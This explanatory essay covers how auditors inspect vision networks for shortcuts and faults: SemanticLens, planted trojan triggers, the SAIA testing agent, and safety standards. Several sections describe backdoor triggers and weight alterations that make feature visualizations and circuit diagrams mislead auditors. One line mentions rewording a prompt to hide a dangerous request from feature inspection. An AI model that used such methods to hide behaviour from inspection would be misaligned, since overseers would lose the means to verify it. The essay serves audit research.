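A network for detecting aircraft once mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. According to Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project*, its training pictures showed the Robinson R66, a helicopter with a rotor pylon shaped like a cone. A test set without traffic cones would have missed this fault. Someone inspecting the network might have caught it by noticing that a detector for plain triangles contributed to the "helicopter" score. Researchers have tried to measure how often inspection works by auditing ordinary models and by planting faults for others to find.

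### How SemanticLens searches a network

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) argues that people should be able to check a network as they check an aeroplane. Engineers build an aeroplane from parts with known functions, such as wings and wheels, and can validate each one. Training produces all of a network's neurons together, without descriptions of what they do. SemanticLens writes those descriptions automatically. The analogy is limited because an engineer can check a wheel against a specification written before the wheel was made, whereas a neuron's description is a guess based on its behaviour.

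For each neuron $k$, the tool collects the pictures that excite it most, usually 30, and crops each to the region responsible. CLIP, or a similar model, turns every crop into a vector, and the tool averages them:

$$\vartheta_k=\frac{1}{|E_k|}\sum_{x\in E_k}F(x)$$

Here $E_k$ is the set of crops and $F$ is the image encoder. To search the network, a user types a phrase such as "palm tree", which CLIP's text encoder turns into a vector $p$. The neuron's match with the phrase is

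$$\cos(p,\vartheta_k)-\cos(p_0,\vartheta_k)$$

where $p_0$ is the vector for an empty prompt. If the two cosines are 0.29 and 0.22, for example, the match is 0.07. To label a neuron, the tool tries every phrase on a list and keeps the best match, or leaves the neuron unlabelled if nothing clearly beats the empty prompt. It can also compare two networks by finding each neuron's closest counterpart in the other one and averaging the similarities.

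For an audit, the user lists the concepts that a class should depend on and those it shouldn't. The tool scores each neuron against both lists, and a separate method estimates how much the neuron contributes to the class score on test pictures. The user then looks for neurons that contribute a lot but match the wrong list or neither.

The descriptions cover only a neuron's strongest responses, and they depend on CLIP's outputs. In the paper's test of label quality, the older method CLIP-Dissect scored slightly higher than SemanticLens (0.588 to 0.542) when each used its best settings.

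### Palm trees, carts and oxen

The main audit covers a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with a long schedule. Several neurons that contributed to the label "ox" matched none of the prepared phrases. When the researchers looked at the pictures associated with these neurons, they found Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, concepts they had not listed or been looking for. All three often accompany oxen in ImageNet.

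To check whether the concepts mattered, they generated pictures that contained them but no ox, then measured how often a real ox picture got a higher "ox" score than a generated one. With a single concept, such as palm trees, the real picture scored higher more than 98 percent of the time. When the generated pictures showed an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, the figure fell to 91 percent, and "ox" was among the network's five highest-scoring labels for over half of them. This is a mild error, since the top label may still be right.

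According to the audit, a second network, VGG-16, also used carts but did not rely on palm trees. As predicted from the audit's descriptions of neurons, replacing a savanna background with palm trees in new pictures affected the ResNet much more than VGG-16.

Dreyer and colleagues extended the audit to 26 other classes and found that the network used unwanted or background concepts in every one, including snow for "shovel", children for "screwdriver" and Black people for "steel drum". This result depends heavily on the lists of valid concepts. The list for "red fox" includes "running through snow" and "camouflaged in grass", so a snow neuron would pass the audit for foxes but fail it for shovels. Oxen were the only class for which the team tested how unwanted concepts affected the output.

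The paper also gives two descriptions of neuron 179 in the same layer of the ResNet. One passage associates it with long-furred animals on grass and another with Indian people. This may be a misprint, or the neuron may be polysemantic.

### Repairing a skin cancer classifier

Dreyer and colleagues also audited a VGG-16 that distinguishes melanoma from other skin conditions. They based their list of valid concepts on the ABCDE rule, which dermatologists use to check for asymmetry, irregular borders, varied colour, large diameter and change over time. Some neurons matched these signs. Others responded to red skin and plasters, which counted strongly towards "not melanoma", or to rulers, which counted slightly more towards melanoma.

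The team tried two repairs. The first removed 40 of the 512 neurons in the last layer before the output. The second retrained the model after deleting training pictures that contained the unwanted objects and pasting artificial versions of those objects onto other pictures at random. Both repairs improved accuracy on clean pictures, with melanoma accuracy rising from 71.4 to 72.8 percent.

Only retraining made the model much less sensitive to the artefacts. When the researchers gave clean pictures a red tint, the pruned model's accuracy on non-melanoma cases still fell by more than 20 points. Either the 40 neurons were not the only ones carrying the shortcut, or the tint also disturbed neurons that had nothing to do with red skin. Removing a suspicious neuron therefore does not show that the fault is gone. Switching off features did reduce reliance on shortcuts in the residual replacement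 model's tests, but those tests involved different networks and objects.

Inspection helped the team find the affected training pictures, but earlier researchers had already reported rulers, plasters and hair as problems in skin lesion data. A developer who had read that earlier research could have pasted rulers onto the training pictures without looking at any neurons. The team's comparison of the original, pruned and retrained models doesn't show how much the inspection added.

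### Faults planted in advance

Nobody can tell how many faults an audit of an ordinary model missed, because nobody has a complete list of them. Casper, Li and colleagues avoided this problem in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) by planting the faults themselves. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on tampered data so that 12 *triggers* led to wrong labels. Four triggers were small patches, including a smiley emoji that made the network label the image "bullfrog" 96 percent of the time. Four were visual styles, such as redrawing the whole picture in the texture of jaguar fur. The other four were everyday objects, such as a fork, which led to the label "cicada" 31 percent of the time.

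The network remained nearly as accurate as before on normal pictures, losing 2.9 points. Researchers call such planted faults *trojans*.

The team first tried 16 saliency methods. Even when the picture contained the trigger, most struggled to locate it better than a simple edge detector did. This was an easy test, because an auditor who already has pictures with the trigger can see the wrong labels directly.

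They then tested nine methods that create or assemble pictures to reveal a trigger. For each method, a separate group of 100 people saw the results and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. With the most successful method, people were right 49 percent of the time. The leading methods included two that optimise a patch to fool the network and one that searches for natural pictures with the same effect. Feature visualizations of a class's output neuron ranged from among the best to among the worst, depending on how the program represented the image. No method helped people find the style triggers.

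On this benchmark, visualizing neurons inside the network worked less well for finding the fault than visualizing the output neuron for the wrong label. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognizes a trigger through several neurons together, and that many of the neurons an auditor looks at have little to do with the trigger.

Researchers competed to improve on these results at a 2024 machine learning security conference. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that one entry beat the 49 percent record. Entrants also tried to identify four more triggers that the organisers had kept secret: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

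| Method | How it looks for a trigger | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Searches for natural patches that fool the network | 1 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | Optimises pictures for the wrong label | 3 of 4 |
| FEUD | Optimises a patch, describes it in words and redraws it | 3 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | Measures the network's sensitivity to named concepts | 4 of 4 |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Trains an image generator to make patches that fool the network | 4 of 4 |

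TextCAVs is the entry that relies most directly on the network's internal activations. It converts a word such as "carrot" into a direction $v_c$ in one layer and calculates

$$S_c=v_c\cdot\nabla_h\,y$$

where $h$ is the layer's activations and $y$ the score of the wrong label. A large $S_c$ means that moving the activations slightly towards "carrot" would raise that score. The method computes $S_c$ for thousands of words in the tampered network and in an ordinary pretrained one, then ranks the words by the difference.

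This comparison removes the many concepts that legitimately support a label, leaving those the tampering added. RFLA-Gen2, the other method that found all four triggers, also used an untampered network for comparison. An auditor rarely has a clean version of the network, and none exists if the model learned a shortcut from its original training data, as the ox classifier did. The methods also started from the wrong label each trigger produced, while a real auditor would have to consider all 1,000 labels without knowing whether there was a fault.

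### Testing from the outside

A more recent approach finds faults without looking inside the model. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, a program that uses a language model to run experiments on a vision model. For example, to test whether a classifier recognises teddy bears by their educational settings, SAIA can generate pictures with and without such settings and compare the scores. If the results contradict the hypothesis, SAIA revises it and tests again. In this case, it found that a child playing with the bear explained the scores better. Most investigations took two to four rounds.

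The team tested SAIA on 130 models with known dependencies. Each combined an object detector with a second model that checked for another property, so that, for example, a bird detector gave lower scores unless the bird was on a beach. SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' responses better than descriptions from three simpler methods did. A language model also compared the descriptions with the true dependencies. For strong dependencies, it chose SAIA's description over a competitor's about 60 percent of the time, modestly above the 50 percent expected by chance.

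The program had more trouble when a model depended on two properties. It identified both in four out of five models that required them together, but in only one out of five where either was enough. Li and colleagues think it usually stopped after finding the first. Inspection could help here, because a list of neurons might show both properties even when either one can produce a high score.

SAIA also found dependencies in existing models. CLIP gave higher scores to teachers in classrooms and scientists in traditional laboratories. YOLOv8, an object detector tested in a driving context, relied on crossings to detect pedestrians. That could be dangerous. The examples show lower scores for pedestrians away from crossings, but they don't establish how many the detector would miss. SAIA's pictures come from an image generator, so it may overlook faults that involve things the generator draws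 badly.

The findings about CLIP also matter for SemanticLens, which uses CLIP to describe neurons. If CLIP associates scientists with laboratories, it could label a neuron that detects laboratory equipment "scientist", which would hide the shortcut the auditor is looking for.

Neither paper compares inspection with outside testing on the same faults. SAIA's benchmark is unsuitable for this comparison, because anyone who opened one of its models would see two separate networks joined. A fair experiment would train faults into a single network, give one team its weights and another only its scores, and count the faults each team found and the false alarms it raised. Until someone runs this experiment, there is little reason to assume inspection finds more.

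### Models altered to mislead an inspection

An audit can also go wrong if someone has altered the model to look harmless. Geirhos and colleagues did this to InceptionV1 by adding units, which an auditor could notice by examining the architecture. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2024) achieves a similar effect by adjusting only the existing weights.

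In the main example, a weapon detector built on CLIP wrongly treats every assault rifle as harmless. Visualizing the model's feature for these rifles originally showed a rifle, which would have alerted an auditor. After the model was altered, the visualization showed a penguin. The altered model still missed every assault rifle, and it recognised 98 percent of other weapons, down from 99.3 percent. Larger networks generally lost less accuracy when altered. Among 16 networks of different sizes, the narrowest lost 30 to 51 points and the widest lost 2 to 5.

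A simple check with real photographs exposed the deception. The set of photographs that most activated the feature hardly changed, and the top 100 contained no penguins. SemanticLens also uses real photographs, so this alteration alone would probably not mislead it.

In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) altered AlexNet to change both the synthetic pictures and the photographs that most excited the neurons across whole layers, while losing less than a percentage point of accuracy. In one layer, the neurons still ranked photographs in broadly the same order as before, so the new pictures were misleading. In another, the old and new rankings had a correlation of −0.28, so those neurons had probably started doing something different, and the new pictures may describe them correctly.

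This first alteration left the circuits mostly intact. The team traced them with the method of *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs*, and in the example they show, at least half of the important channels in each earlier layer remained. They then designed a second alteration to target the circuits. It changed which channels the method selected but had little effect on the network's accuracy or the behaviour of the neuron at the end of the circuit. The old and new circuits both looked plausible to a person reading the diagrams. Altering several circuits at once without losing accuracy was harder.

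The new circuit diagrams may have been accurate, because the altered network may really have computed the same result by a different route. Unlike Bareeva's team, Nanfack and colleagues did not hide a harmful behaviour. Their result still shows that an auditor can't treat a plausible diagram as proof that the circuit is genuine. Their alteration worked against a method that estimates importance from gradients. Vi-CD instead cuts each connection and measures the effect, so it might resist the same alteration, but they did not test it.

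Rewording a prompt can mislead an auditor even if nobody alters the model. In one example from Ladner and Althoff, rewording a dangerous request with synonyms makes a language model's sparse features appear to concern an ordinary workplace.

### What safety standards ask for

For road vehicles, the most relevant document is ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI safety. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes it as a complement to two older standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but isn't capable enough. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers derive safety requirements from sources that include the system's function, the range of inputs it must handle and weaknesses that appear in operation.

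*Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi et al., 2026) examines what these three standards and AMLAS, a six-stage guide to safety assurance for machine learning, require of explanations. Priyadershi et al. report that ISO/PAS 8800 lists explainability as a safety-related property and requires developers to analyse chains of cause and effect. They interpret this as requiring evidence from interventions, in which someone changes a possible cause and observes the result. On that reading, an ablation or activation patching experiment could qualify, but a saliency map would not.

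That interpretation is more specific than the standards. Priyadershi et al. note that the standards describe required outcomes without prescribing methods, so a manufacturer could offer circuit evidence. But nothing in their account suggests that an assessor must ask for it or accept it, and the manufacturer would still have to show that the circuit explains the hazard in question, such as a missed pedestrian.

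The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. Two of its main themes are explainability and *learning assurance*, which concerns evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The guidance gives researchers a reason to examine a model's internal features, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a way to do so.

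The researchers trained a vision transformer to locate points on a runway, then split its activations for each image tile into a sparse set of features. They argue that a developer must at least separate *content* (such as the runway) from *style* (such as the look of the scene) and show that the predictions rely largely on content. Monitoring the same features during flight could also detect unfamiliar conditions. This would address a fault like the one involving the traffic cone more directly than a test score does, provided the feature labels were correct.

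The paper presents its results as a first piece of the evidence that EASA's guidance calls for. These results describe features in the model's activations, but a circuit would also have to show how the network computes those features and turns them into a runway position. EASA does not appear to have approved a vision system based on either kind of evidence.
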